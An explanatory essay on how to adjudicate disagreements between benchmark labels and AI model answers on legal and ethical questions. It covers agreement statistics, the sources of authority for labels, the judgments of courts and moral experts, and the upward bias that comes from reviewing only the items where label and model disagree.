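# Adjudicating ground truth when benchmark labels and model outputs disagree on legal and ethical questions

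## What a label is and what a disagreement can mean

Researchers test the legal and ethical judgment of AI language models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test items with stored answers, and a program that scores a model by comparing its answers with the stored ones. People write the stored answers, or the programs that compute them, and they make mistakes. For example, RuleArena Tax, a benchmark built on US tax forms, has an item whose stored answer is a refund of $387. Xiao and Cai showed in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) that this answer is wrong. The form supplied with the item requires a zero where a certain subtotal is negative, so the taxpayer actually owes $703. The scoring program marked a model's correct answer of $703 as wrong.

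A benchmark label is the answer that a benchmark stores for an item. When a model's answer differs from the label, someone may review the item further to decide which answer will count. This review is called adjudication, and its outcome directly affects the model's score. Anyone can settle the tax dispute by reading the form. Many disputes over normative questions (what a rule requires, or what someone ought to do) have no such document to settle them, so a reviewer has to ask how the label was produced.

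### Labels, rubrics and reference standards

ETHICS, a widely used benchmark of moral judgment, has more than 130,000 short scenarios, such as "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat." According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), the benchmark's makers screened raters with qualification tests, collected several ratings per item, threw out ambiguous items, and kept an item only if enough raters agreed (four out of five, for example). A label made this way records what most of the raters thought. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), which uses ETHICS, treats the ETHICS labels as an "operational normative reference" rather than as objective moral truth.

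Some tasks, such as writing a memo of legal advice, have no short answer to store. For these, benchmark writers draw up a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a program uses to score the text. The criteria might include whether the memo mentions the filing deadline and names the right court. Each criterion is a judgment that someone made beforehand, and it can be wrong in the same ways as a label.

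The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question. The method may combine several tests, in which case the rule for combining them is part of the standard, but it must not use the result of the test being evaluated. If a manufacturer compares its test with anything weaker, the FDA wants the result reported as agreement, not accuracy. By that rule, many published benchmark "accuracies" are agreement rates. For example, a model that scores 89% on moral scenarios has matched the raters' majority label 89% of the time.

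### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two sources give the same answer. Some of that agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians, A and C, each classify the same 20 fetal heart traces as abnormal or normal. The same arithmetic applies if A is the benchmark label and C is the model.

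| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The two agree on 6 + 11 = 17 traces, or 85%. If each doctor sorted at random but kept to their own rate of "abnormal", 30% for A and 45% for C, both would choose abnormal 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the time and normal 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of the time, so they would agree 52% of the time by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

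Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. If a benchmark labels 5 of 100 contracts as non-compliant, a model that always answers "compliant" agrees with 95% of the labels, but its kappa is 0 and it finds none of the non-compliant contracts. The FDA discourages reporting any measure of overall agreement by itself, including kappa, and asks for the full two-by-two table.

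Comparing kappas calculated in different ways can also mislead. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 500 items drawn from ETHICS and compared the majority answer with seven models' answers. The top three models matched the majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, with kappas of about 0.85. The human annotators agreed with one another on 88.1%, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.755. The kappas differ far more than the percentages, probably because the models' kappas pool five tasks with different answer words, which makes chance agreement look rarer. On a single yes-or-no task with both answers equally common, 89% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78.

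Neither measure shows whether a judgment is correct. The obstetricians' table doesn't show whether the three disputed traces were abnormal, or whether both doctors were right about the other 17. The FDA warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree, no statistical method can determine which one erred. A model and a label can likewise both be wrong on agreed items, those where they match. Reviewing only the disagreements, a practice known as discrepant resolution, leaves the agreed items unexamined.

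People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues asked both to pick, from ten moral principles, the ones that made an act wrong. The overlap between people's and models' choices was 0.35, where 1 means identical choices. The overlap among people was 0.42, so models did not disagree with people much more than people disagreed with each other.

### Five causes of a disagreement

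The label may be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-review system in which a program converted reviewers' feedback into labels and defaulted to "non-violative" whenever it failed to find a certain string in the metadata. One agreement lacked tax clauses required in its jurisdiction, but the program labeled it compliant. When the model correctly flagged the omission, the scorer counted the flag as a false alarm. An ethics exam would contain the same sort of clerical error if its answer key gave Mill's view of lying for a question about Kant's.

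Often, though, the model is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a check of cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the label differed. The label was right in 65.4% of the checked cases and wrong in 23.8%, as judged by an AI verifier with access to authoritative sources and later validated by people. The proportions may well differ in law, but disagreement from many models is weak evidence by itself that a label is wrong. A basketball league's contract rules, taken from the audit by Xiao and Cai, illustrate how a model can err on a legal question. A general clause allows annual raises of 8%, but an exception caps them at 5% for players whom a team signs and immediately trades. A model that applies only the general clause will wrongly approve a 6% raise in such a deal. On the ethical side, a model that excuses the expired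 meat because the dog enjoyed it has overlooked the risk to the dog.

A third possibility is that the scoring program misread a good answer. LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, includes a set of tax calculations whose scorer deleted decimal points, so $259,487.13 became 25,948,713 and failed against a label of $259,487. The scorer also rejected zero even when it was the right answer. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and rescored the same outputs, the number of accepted answers for three models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. Keyword-matching scorers have similar trouble with moral verdicts. Some models in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) answered "morally questionable" or "NTA", a Reddit forum's shorthand for "not the asshole", and the scorer could not parse either.

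Grading faults can outnumber all others. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and judged about 30 invalid; grading faults accounted for more than 90% of those. Scorers can also give a model credit for a wrong answer, and these errors end up among the items where the label and the output appear to agree. In a workplace task that asked a model to tell managers whether their budgets were sufficient, Xiao and Cai found that replies with the budget verdict reversed still earned full credit as long as the totals were right.

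An item can also be underdetermined, meaning that the rules and facts it gives do not settle a single answer. One LegalBench tax item, for example, omits the tax rate schedule needed to answer it. An ethical item that asks whether a father was wrong to read his daughter's messages, but gives neither her age nor his reason, is also underdetermined. Adding the missing information fixes the item but changes the question, so the models have to answer again.

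Finally, two answers may be defensible even when all the facts are known. Suppose a contract requires the buyer to report defects "within a reasonable time", and the buyer took three weeks. Competent lawyers may disagree about whether that was reasonable. Strictly speaking, this item is underdetermined too, but another fact would not make them agree. In ethics, *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark that asks for the moral of a fable, anticipates that a supposedly wrong option might suit a fable better than the original moral, or mean nearly the same. Two annotators read each fable, and those where both missed the stored moral were reviewed again. In all, 152 fables needed at least one option replaced.

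### How often labels are wrong

Researchers long worried more about errors in training data than in test data. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio datasets. They used trained models to flag items whose labels looked improbable, then showed the flagged items (for the two largest datasets, a sample) to five online workers each. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average across the datasets (an earlier abstract of the paper gives 54%). Estimated error rates ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10.12% for a set of quick sketches. The average was 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the unflagged items.

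Bad labels were easier to find than good replacements. In ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, 2,916 labels failed the workers' check, but a majority backed the algorithm's proposed replacement for only 1,428 of them. Deciding whether a film review is positive or negative was the closest of the ten tasks to a judgment call. In that task, 725 labels failed the check, and a majority chose the opposite answer for only 173 of them.

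MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is closer to law and ethics because it includes professional law, business ethics and moral disputes. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 questions from each subject and called the result MMLU-Redux. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Only 1.42% of questions have a wrong answer key, though people sometimes mistake the 6.49% figure for that share. Another 1.54% have more than one right option, 0.62% have none, and the remaining 2.9% or so have an unclear question or unclear options.

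Wrong keys make up an even smaller share of the faults in law. Of the 100 professional law questions, 18 were faulty: 11 had several right answers, 5 were unclear, and 2 had the wrong key. All 14 faulty questions in business ethics were unclear, while moral disputes had 3 unclear questions and 1 wrong key. Gema and colleagues also point out that the law questions assume US law without saying so, so some answers depend on a fact the model isn't given. These counts are small, and the annotators were authors of the paper who looked for each question's source online. They measured agreement between annotators in five subjects, none of them law or ethics. Still, a reviewer of legal items will probably find more bad questions than wrong keys.

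Errors of this size do not always change which model ranks first. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels in two image datasets, the rankings did not change. When Gema and colleagues kept only the sound questions, rankings changed in several subjects. In professional law, the leader stayed first, but GPT-4 dropped from second to sixth. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces faulty answer keys from older benchmarks into newer ones, whose makers had treated the source labels as settled.

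### Questions that no later fact settles

A worker who doubts the label on a photograph can look at the photograph, and a doctor who doubts a test result can often wait and see how the patient does. The FDA accepts such follow-up as part of a reference standard. But no later event will reveal whether a contract term was unfair or whether someone should have kept a promise. No court decides the question about the promise. A court may rule on the contract, but its ruling is another judgment that binds in one jurisdiction, and a higher court can reverse it.

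The contrast is one of degree. Some legal items, like the $387 refund, can be settled by arithmetic once the form is available, and some technical questions are hard to check. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports a review of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. Among the items already under suspicion, only about half the stored answers proved fully valid, and the reviewers marked many as uncertain. But uncertainty about a moral answer can remain after everyone has done the work, while uncertainty about a chemistry answer usually means that nobody has done it yet.

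Medicine also has conditions for which no reference standard exists, and the FDA allows an expert panel to construct one. It recommends that the panel work independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen, and that the test's labeling describe the constructed standard clearly. Legal and ethical items usually have no reference standard either, so a label is only as good as the procedure that produced it, including who the judges were, what information they had, and how they handled disagreements. A reviewer who wants to overturn a label needs a better procedure, because there is no better measurement to appeal to.

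## Deciding what makes an answer right and who may say so

Suppose a benchmark question is whether a landlord may keep part of a tenant's deposit to replace a worn carpet, and the label is "no". A reviewer could check that label against the housing statute, a court's ruling on the dispute, the opinion of several housing lawyers, the rules of the website that arranged the rental, or a poll of renters. These sources could disagree without anyone having made a mistake, because each answers a different question. Nobody can show that the label is wrong until someone specifies which question it was supposed to answer.

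### Five kinds of authority

| Authority | What the label means | What would show it to be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text of a rule | The rule gives this answer on the stated facts | An overlooked exception or amendment, or a slip in applying the rule |
| A court's decision | This court decided the case this way | A misread record; if the label is offered as current law, also a reversal or a later overruling |
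| An expert panel | Qualified people reached this answer by a stated procedure | A breach of the procedure, missing information, or a different answer from a better-informed panel |
| The organization that wrote a policy | The organization wants its policy applied this way | A statement by the organization, or its settled practice, to the contrary |
| A surveyed population | Most of a named group held this view at a certain time | A biased or very small sample, or a misleading question |

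The wording of a law or policy often leaves a question open. A statute that forbids deductions for "ordinary wear and tear" does not specify how worn a carpet may be, so the answer has to come from courts or from people who know how courts rule. An organization can fill such gaps in its own policy by deciding what the policy means. In some tests of legal document search, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority has a similar power to decide which documents count as relevant. But the organization may also have built the model, which would give it a reason to interpret its policy after the fact to match the model's answer. People who relied on the published wording could fairly object to an interpretation that was never published.

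When benchmark makers write instructions for their labelers, they choose whose judgment counts as correct, often without saying so. A reviewer who later replaces a crowd's majority view with a philosopher's has made a new benchmark rather than corrected an error, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones.

### Whether the procedure finds the answer or makes it

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished procedures that aim at a right result from procedures that create one. A criminal trial is his example of imperfect procedural justice. The defendant either committed the crime or did not, and a trial that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person. Gambling is his example of pure procedural justice. If people bet freely and nobody cheats, any final distribution of money is fair, because no separate standard determines who ought to have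 won.

The $387 tax refund is like the trial, because the right answer doesn't depend on what the panel decides. The form yields a debt of $703, so a panel that voted unanimously for the refund would still be wrong. A contract that lets a named surveyor set the price of a house is closer to the bet, since the price is whatever the surveyor honestly says it is. Both kinds of question can come up about the same facts, as when a committee's vote settles whether a medical study has ethical approval but not whether the study is ethical.

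The kind of procedure a review follows determines which objections to its result are valid. If the right answer exists independently of the procedure, new evidence can reopen a label, and it makes sense to estimate how often the panel errs. If the procedure makes the answer, the only valid objection is that someone broke the procedure, and a second panel might decide differently without either being mistaken. Rawls adds that a pure procedure must actually be carried out. A distribution of money isn't fair just because fair bets could have led to it. So when a label's authority comes from the panel having met, a model cannot supply that label, even if it predicts the panel's votes very accurately.

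Polls may look like pure procedures, but they aren't. What a population thinks is a fact, and a poll can miss it.

Adjudicated labels on law and ethics are mostly like the rulings of an official scorer in a game, an example the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart uses in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The scorer's ruling is final, and the score stands even if the ruling was a mistake. The ruling can be mistaken because the scorer is trying to apply a rule that the players can also read. A panel can likewise have the final say on a model's score and still be wrong about the law.

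### Finding facts and judging breaches

One way to handle a hard normative question is to break it into factual ones. If a dress code bans short skirts, adjudicators could report only whether the skirt is short and then apply the rule to that report. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same answers as asking people directly whether the rule was broken. They wrote four codes, covering clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and forum comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers saw an image or a comment and said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The researchers recorded a violation if a worker found any of the three. Another group read the code and said whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20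 people in each group judged every item.

The workers who only reported facts produced more violations than the other group, although the two methods ought to agree. The average share of "violation" verdicts differed by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and by under 8 points for clothing and comments. The groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the individual comments and 37.8% of the individual meals. Among meals on which the workers reporting facts disagreed with each other, the groups differed significantly on 63%.

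Several explanations failed to account for the gap. It remained when the fact-finders learned the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Asking for the verdict before or after the reasons made no significant difference, and neither did asking about compliance instead of violation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. The experiment did not test that explanation directly. Its participants were online workers applying invented rules, so the size of the effect among lawyers is unknown.

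The difference also affected models. Training a model on the fact-based labels and testing it on direct judgments reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels.

If a benchmark's original labelers judged breaches directly and the review panel fills in a checklist of facts, the panel will probably find more breaches, and some of its "corrections" will come from the changed question. Rubrics that split a judgment into criteria carry the same risk. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that direct judgment is the right target when the aim is to reproduce human judgments about violations. That argument is weaker where the law prescribes a list of elements, since a tribunal that must find each element of an offense cannot judge one of them leniently because the overall verdict seems harsh. Outside such cases, a panel should answer the same question the labelers answered.

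### Recording opinions or applying a policy

The instructions also determine whether a disagreement among labelers is an error at all. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. Under the descriptive paradigm, labelers give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. Under the prescriptive paradigm, they set their views aside and apply one view, which the guidelines spell out. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for labels built from reported facts, and would put both of these paradigms under that heading.)

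Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group was asked whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and agreed 73.9% of the time on average (kappa 0.20). Another received detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7% of the time (kappa 0.78). The third was asked whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech" but received only a short definition. It agreed 72.5% of the time (kappa 0.15), no better than the group giving personal opinions. A benchmark with official-sounding instructions and a one-line definition may therefore contain personal opinions, even if its makers didn't intend it to.

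Under the prescriptive paradigm, a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and a reviewer can find out which. High agreement shows that people applied the guidelines consistently, but the guidelines may still be bad. Under the descriptive paradigm, a dissenting labeler may just hold a different view, and the only evidence against the label is that a labeler misread the item or that the survey misrepresents the group. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets follow neither paradigm clearly, so the labels neither record the range of opinion nor apply one standard.

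In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a model trained to give moral verdicts on short descriptions of everyday situations. Its training data came largely from online forums and crowd workers, and they presented it as a model of descriptive ethics. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a system which answers "you shouldn't" to a situation it has never seen is telling people what to do, and so turns a record of what some people thought into a norm.

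Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgments. In 1907 Francis Galton found that the average guess in a contest to judge an ox's weight was very close to the truth. Crowds do well at such tasks because anyone can check the answer. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, and point out that prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe. They also argue that ethical views change through debate, and that people have no way to contest a model's verdict. Some of Delphi's data was not about morality. For example, when asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, Delphi answered "it's bad", which is medical advice.

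The objection is to how people use the labels, and a benchmark can answer it by reporting agreement with a named group instead of moral accuracy. A reviewer should also accept, given the Roma example, that if a majority can be wrong about ethics, collecting more votes cannot by itself show that a disputed label is right.

Some benchmarks now ask both what is likely to happen in a scenario and what should happen. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, gave models 697 pairs of equally qualified people who differed in race, gender or other characteristics, and asked separately who was likely to be favored and who should be. Picking the white candidate may be a reasonable prediction of what a biased employer will do but a bad answer about what the employer ought to do. The researchers measured how much more often a model treated the pair equally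 when deciding than when predicting. The difference in rates averaged +0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.14 for GPT-5.5, so models vary widely in whether they separate the two questions. The label for the "should" question also rests on a choice, since Bhargava and colleagues take equal treatment as the target but acknowledge that some theories of justice would favor the disadvantaged candidate.

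### What the court did and what the law requires

Court records are a convenient source of legal labels because they show who won, but who won depends partly on who was judging. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22,361 bail decisions by magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, a magistrate reached the same result as in their own earlier cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates reached the same result only about 55% of the time. The cases were matched on recorded facts only, so some may have differed in ways the data missed.

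In the study, 2% to 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate, fitted none of the simple models that otherwise described that magistrate well. The researchers read the records for a sample of these decisions, and every one involved a data error, charges outside the county, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the dataset lacked. A benchmark built from this data would include labels that nobody could work out from the item alone.

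Averaging judges' decisions removes some of the noise but doesn't settle who has the authority to say what is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models' sentences with the average sentence that judges gave, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct one. All the models came closer to that average than individual judges did, which the study takes as a sign of greater accuracy. But any system that reliably gives middling sentences will do well on this measure, and if judges as a group are too harsh, the system will be reliably too harsh as well.

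Experiments give a cleaner comparison, because everyone decides the same case. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 (they count 31 judges in the original experiment). Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as the model did. Prompting the model to act more like a human judge did not work.

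In another experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) had 61 federal judges decide a fictitious case about which state's law governed a car accident. The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, and the accident was in Kansas or Nebraska. Depending on the court, judges had to apply either a fixed rule (the law of the place of the accident) or a looser standard (the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case). The evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions was weak. Spamann and Klerman note that judges who were supposed to use the looser standard tended to decide by the fixed rule. AI models given the same kind of problem applied the governing law consistently and without mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture that Posner gave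 in April 2026.

A benchmark that used the judges' decisions in these cases as labels would mark the models wrong for following doctrine, yet there is a good case that the models were right. The researchers chose the defendant's character to be legally irrelevant, so a judge who responded to it treated like cases differently. Some judges in the accident case also got facts or law plainly wrong. An item that asks what the law requires should not reward those mistakes just because judges made them.

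The first argument for the judges is that the legal materials left them room to decide. Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent in the war crimes case as weak, so a model that follows it strongly may be giving it more weight than it deserves. A standard like "most significant relationship" also leaves room for discretion, so a result that departs from the obvious reading need not be an error. Posner argues that judging has never been mechanical and that models learn from published opinions, which give only the official account of how judges decide. He asks whether anyone would want law students, who are also strict about rules, to be judges. Nathalie Smuha argues in an article on judicial AI, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), that anyone who claims to improve judging assumes an ideal of good judging, and that this ideal includes human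 virtues as well as knowledge of law.

The evidence that sympathy sways judges is too mixed for either side to rely on heavily. The effect appeared in an experiment with about 30 judges, but Klerman and Spamann found no sign of it with 61. Posner and Saran conclude that whether the model was the better judge may depend on questions in legal philosophy that scholars have argued over for centuries. Benchmark designers can avoid most of these questions by asking something narrower. The label for "How does current doctrine resolve this?" should be based on legal sources, and the label for "How would a federal judge probably rule?" on judges' decisions. A label for "How should the court rule?" will still reflect one side of the philosophical dispute.

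### Why a legal label needs a place and a date

Even a label based on doctrine can be right in one case and wrong in another. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a US federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A federal rule sets a 30-day limit, but a neighboring provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Answering "yes, 30 days" would therefore be wrong despite citing a real and relevant rule, though the same answer would be right if the opponent had been a private company.

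Taranukhin and Shwartz call the missing element legal warrant. A source warrants a claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant jurisdiction, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal status that the answer gives it. A dissenting opinion, for instance, cannot warrant a statement of settled law. Because warrant depends on context as well as on the claim and the source, a label that omits the context is incomplete. They want each benchmark item to record the jurisdiction, court, date and stage of the proceedings, along with the acceptable sources. They also allow a finding of "unsettled" when authorities conflict or none controls.

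The correct answer to a legal question can depend on the date, because the law can change after a label is written. Kansas capped what an injured person could recover for pain and suffering until the state's supreme court struck down the cap in *Hilburn v. Enerpipe Ltd.* (2019). A label written in 2018 that applies the cap was correct at the time, and a model that ignores the cap today is also correct. If the item has no date, adjudicators will argue over who is right when the problem is that the question omits the date.

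Survey labels also need a place and a date. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 models' answers with those of 100 people on how widely others would agree with 400 moral rules of thumb. The people all lived in the United States and answered between November 2019 and May 2020, while the models answered in August 2024. The researchers warn that norms may have shifted in between. They used each rule's most common answer as the human view, but agreement among the people was about zero after correcting for chance, so a different hundred Americans might well have produced different labels.

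### Whether to defer to moral experts

Moral philosophers are a possible alternative to majorities, but they do not agree on theory. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), about 1,800 philosophers said which views they accepted or leaned toward. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, drew 37%. Deontology, which starts from duties, drew 32%, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, drew 31%.

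Philosophers agree more on some particular cases. About 75% considered capital punishment impermissible, against 18% who considered it permissible, and 82% considered a first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, against 13% who did not. On whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, 63% would divert it and 13% would not. But when saving the five meant pushing a man off a footbridge, 56% would not push him and 22% would. A majority of philosophers would therefore support a label of "do not push", but more than a fifth would agree with a model that gave the opposite answer. How to score such a split is a separate problem from who should decide.

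In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued for deferring to moral philosophers because they know the concepts and standard arguments, can spot an invalid inference, and can think about moral problems full time. Other things being equal, he argued, they should reach sounder conclusions than people without these advantages. Their advantage is easy to demonstrate for some disputed labels. For example, whether Kant's view permits lying to a murderer is a question about a text, and a Kant scholar will answer it better than a crowd.

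One reason to doubt the experts is that nobody can check their record on substantive moral questions, as Sarah McGrath argued in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). People can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but they have no independent access to the moral facts to check an ethicist's verdicts. Training also doesn't seem to remove ordinary biases. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) that the order in which philosophers read trolley-type cases changed their answers about as much as it changed other people's, even when the philosophers specialized in the subject. Agreement within a profession may also partly reflect who chooses to join it.

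Public trust is a poor substitute for a track record. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. If such ratings conferred authority, the model would outrank the ethicist, and its own answers could serve as the ground truth for grading it. But the ratings measure readers' impressions of the advice, and readers may rate a bad answer highly because it is fluent and agreeable.

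A reasonable policy is to defer to ethicists on whether an answer states a theory correctly, whether its argument is valid, and whether it overlooks someone the act would harm, because others can check their work on these questions. Their verdict on any other disputed question is the considered opinion of a well-prepared panel, and the benchmark should label it as such.

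## Choosing which items to review

Reviewers usually look for wrong labels among the items where the model's answer differs from the label. There are relatively few of these, and they include every item where a wrong label caused a correct answer to be marked wrong. But if reviewers check only these items and then recompute the score, the new score will be too high if the model gave the same wrong answer as the label on any item, even if the reviewers make no mistakes. Medical researchers debated this practice, called discrepant resolution, in the 1990s, and their arithmetic applies to benchmarks almost unchanged.

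### Why the score can only rise

Reviewing only the items where the model's answer and the label disagree can raise the model's score but can't lower it. If reviewers side with the model, the label changes and the score rises. If they uphold the label, the score stays the same. It also stays the same if they decide that both answers are wrong, which is possible on items with more than two options. The score could fall only if reviewers found a wrong label on an item where the model's answer matched the label, and they don't review those items.

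Such items exist because people and models make the same mistakes. In the question about appealing against the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, a labeler who overlooks the longer deadline for cases involving federal agencies will record "30 days" as the answer. A model that also overlooks it will receive full credit, and the error won't show in the results. Reviewing only disagreements therefore corrects label errors that lower the model's score but leaves those that raise it.

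The FDA guidance on diagnostic tests illustrates this with an invented study of 220 people. A new test and an older, imperfect test each classify everyone as positive or negative. The last two columns show what a reference standard would find if the researchers applied it to all 220.

| New test | Older test | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
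| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests agree on 40 + 171 = 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. Suppose the researchers apply the reference standard only to the nine people on whom the tests disagree. Its results match the new test's for eight people and the older test's for one. The researchers replace the older test's eight wrong results, and agreement rises to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%.

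The new test was actually right about 39 + 5 + 3 + 165 = 212 people (96.4%). It made eight errors, seven of which the older test also made. Both tests gave a positive result for one healthy person and missed six people who had the condition. Because the tests agreed about these seven people, nobody rechecked them, and all seven errors appear as correct results in the revised table.

The error is larger for the less common result. In the revised table, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 people with the condition, or 97.8%. It actually detected 44 of 51, or 86.3%. A benchmark of mostly compliant contracts would have the same problem. If the labeler and the model both missed a violation, the revised score would not count it as a miss, and the model would seem much better at finding violations than it is.

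The FDA adds that even flipping a coin instead of using the reference standard would improve the apparent agreement. With nine disagreements, coin flips would resolve four or five in the new test's favor on average, raising agreement to about 98%. A higher score after such a review is therefore not evidence that the reviewers judged the items correctly.

For these reasons, the FDA advises against using revised results to estimate either accuracy or agreement. Researchers should report the original figures with confidence intervals and give any retest results separately. Estimating accuracy requires applying a reference standard to at least some of the cases on which the two tests agreed. According to the guidance, rerunning either test on the disputed cases provides no useful information about performance. The equivalent for a benchmark would be asking the model a second time or sending the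 item back through the original labeling procedure.

### The dispute over chlamydia tests

The argument began with DNA tests for *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium. The established method was culture, which means growing the bacterium from a specimen. Culture misses some infections, so when a DNA test was positive and culture was negative, the DNA test might well have been right. Researchers ran a further test on those specimens, reclassified the confirmed ones as infected, and recalculated the DNA test's performance.

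Hadgu (1996) objected in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, published in *The Lancet*, that this biases the estimates upward even when the further test is perfect. He concluded that nobody should use the technique to evaluate a diagnostic test. Schachter, Stamm and Quinn replied in the same journal later that year, defending the practice in *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis*. William Miller sided with the critics in *Bias in Discrepant Analysis: When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (1998).

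The defenders reasonably pointed out that the uncorrected figures are biased too. If culture misses many infections, a better test will look worse than it is, because every infection that only the better test detects counts as a false positive. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998) compared the two biases under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. Discrepant resolution biased estimates of specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative) only slightly, and generally less than using culture alone did. The estimates of sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) were much less reliable, because they depended critically on whether culture never gives a false positive or very occasionally does.

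Whether reviewing only the disagreements brings a benchmark score closer to the true accuracy depends on two quantities. Let *s* be the share of items on which the model and the label give the same wrong answer, and let *l* be the share on which the label is wrong and the model is right. The raw score equals the true accuracy plus *s*, because it counts those shared wrong answers as correct, minus *l*, because it counts those right answers as wrong. A perfect review of the disagreements corrects the second error but not the first, so the revised score is too high by exactly *s*. It is closer to the true accuracy than the raw score only if *l* is more than twice *s*.

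Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) point out in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that resolving disagreements always raises the measured figures but doesn't always make them more biased. In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, the new test has a true sensitivity of 95.6% but a measured sensitivity of 90% when judged against the older test. Resolving all the disagreements would raise the measured figure to 98.6%, which is too high but nearer the truth. In the FDA's example, by contrast, resolution increased the error in the agreement figure from half a percentage point to three.

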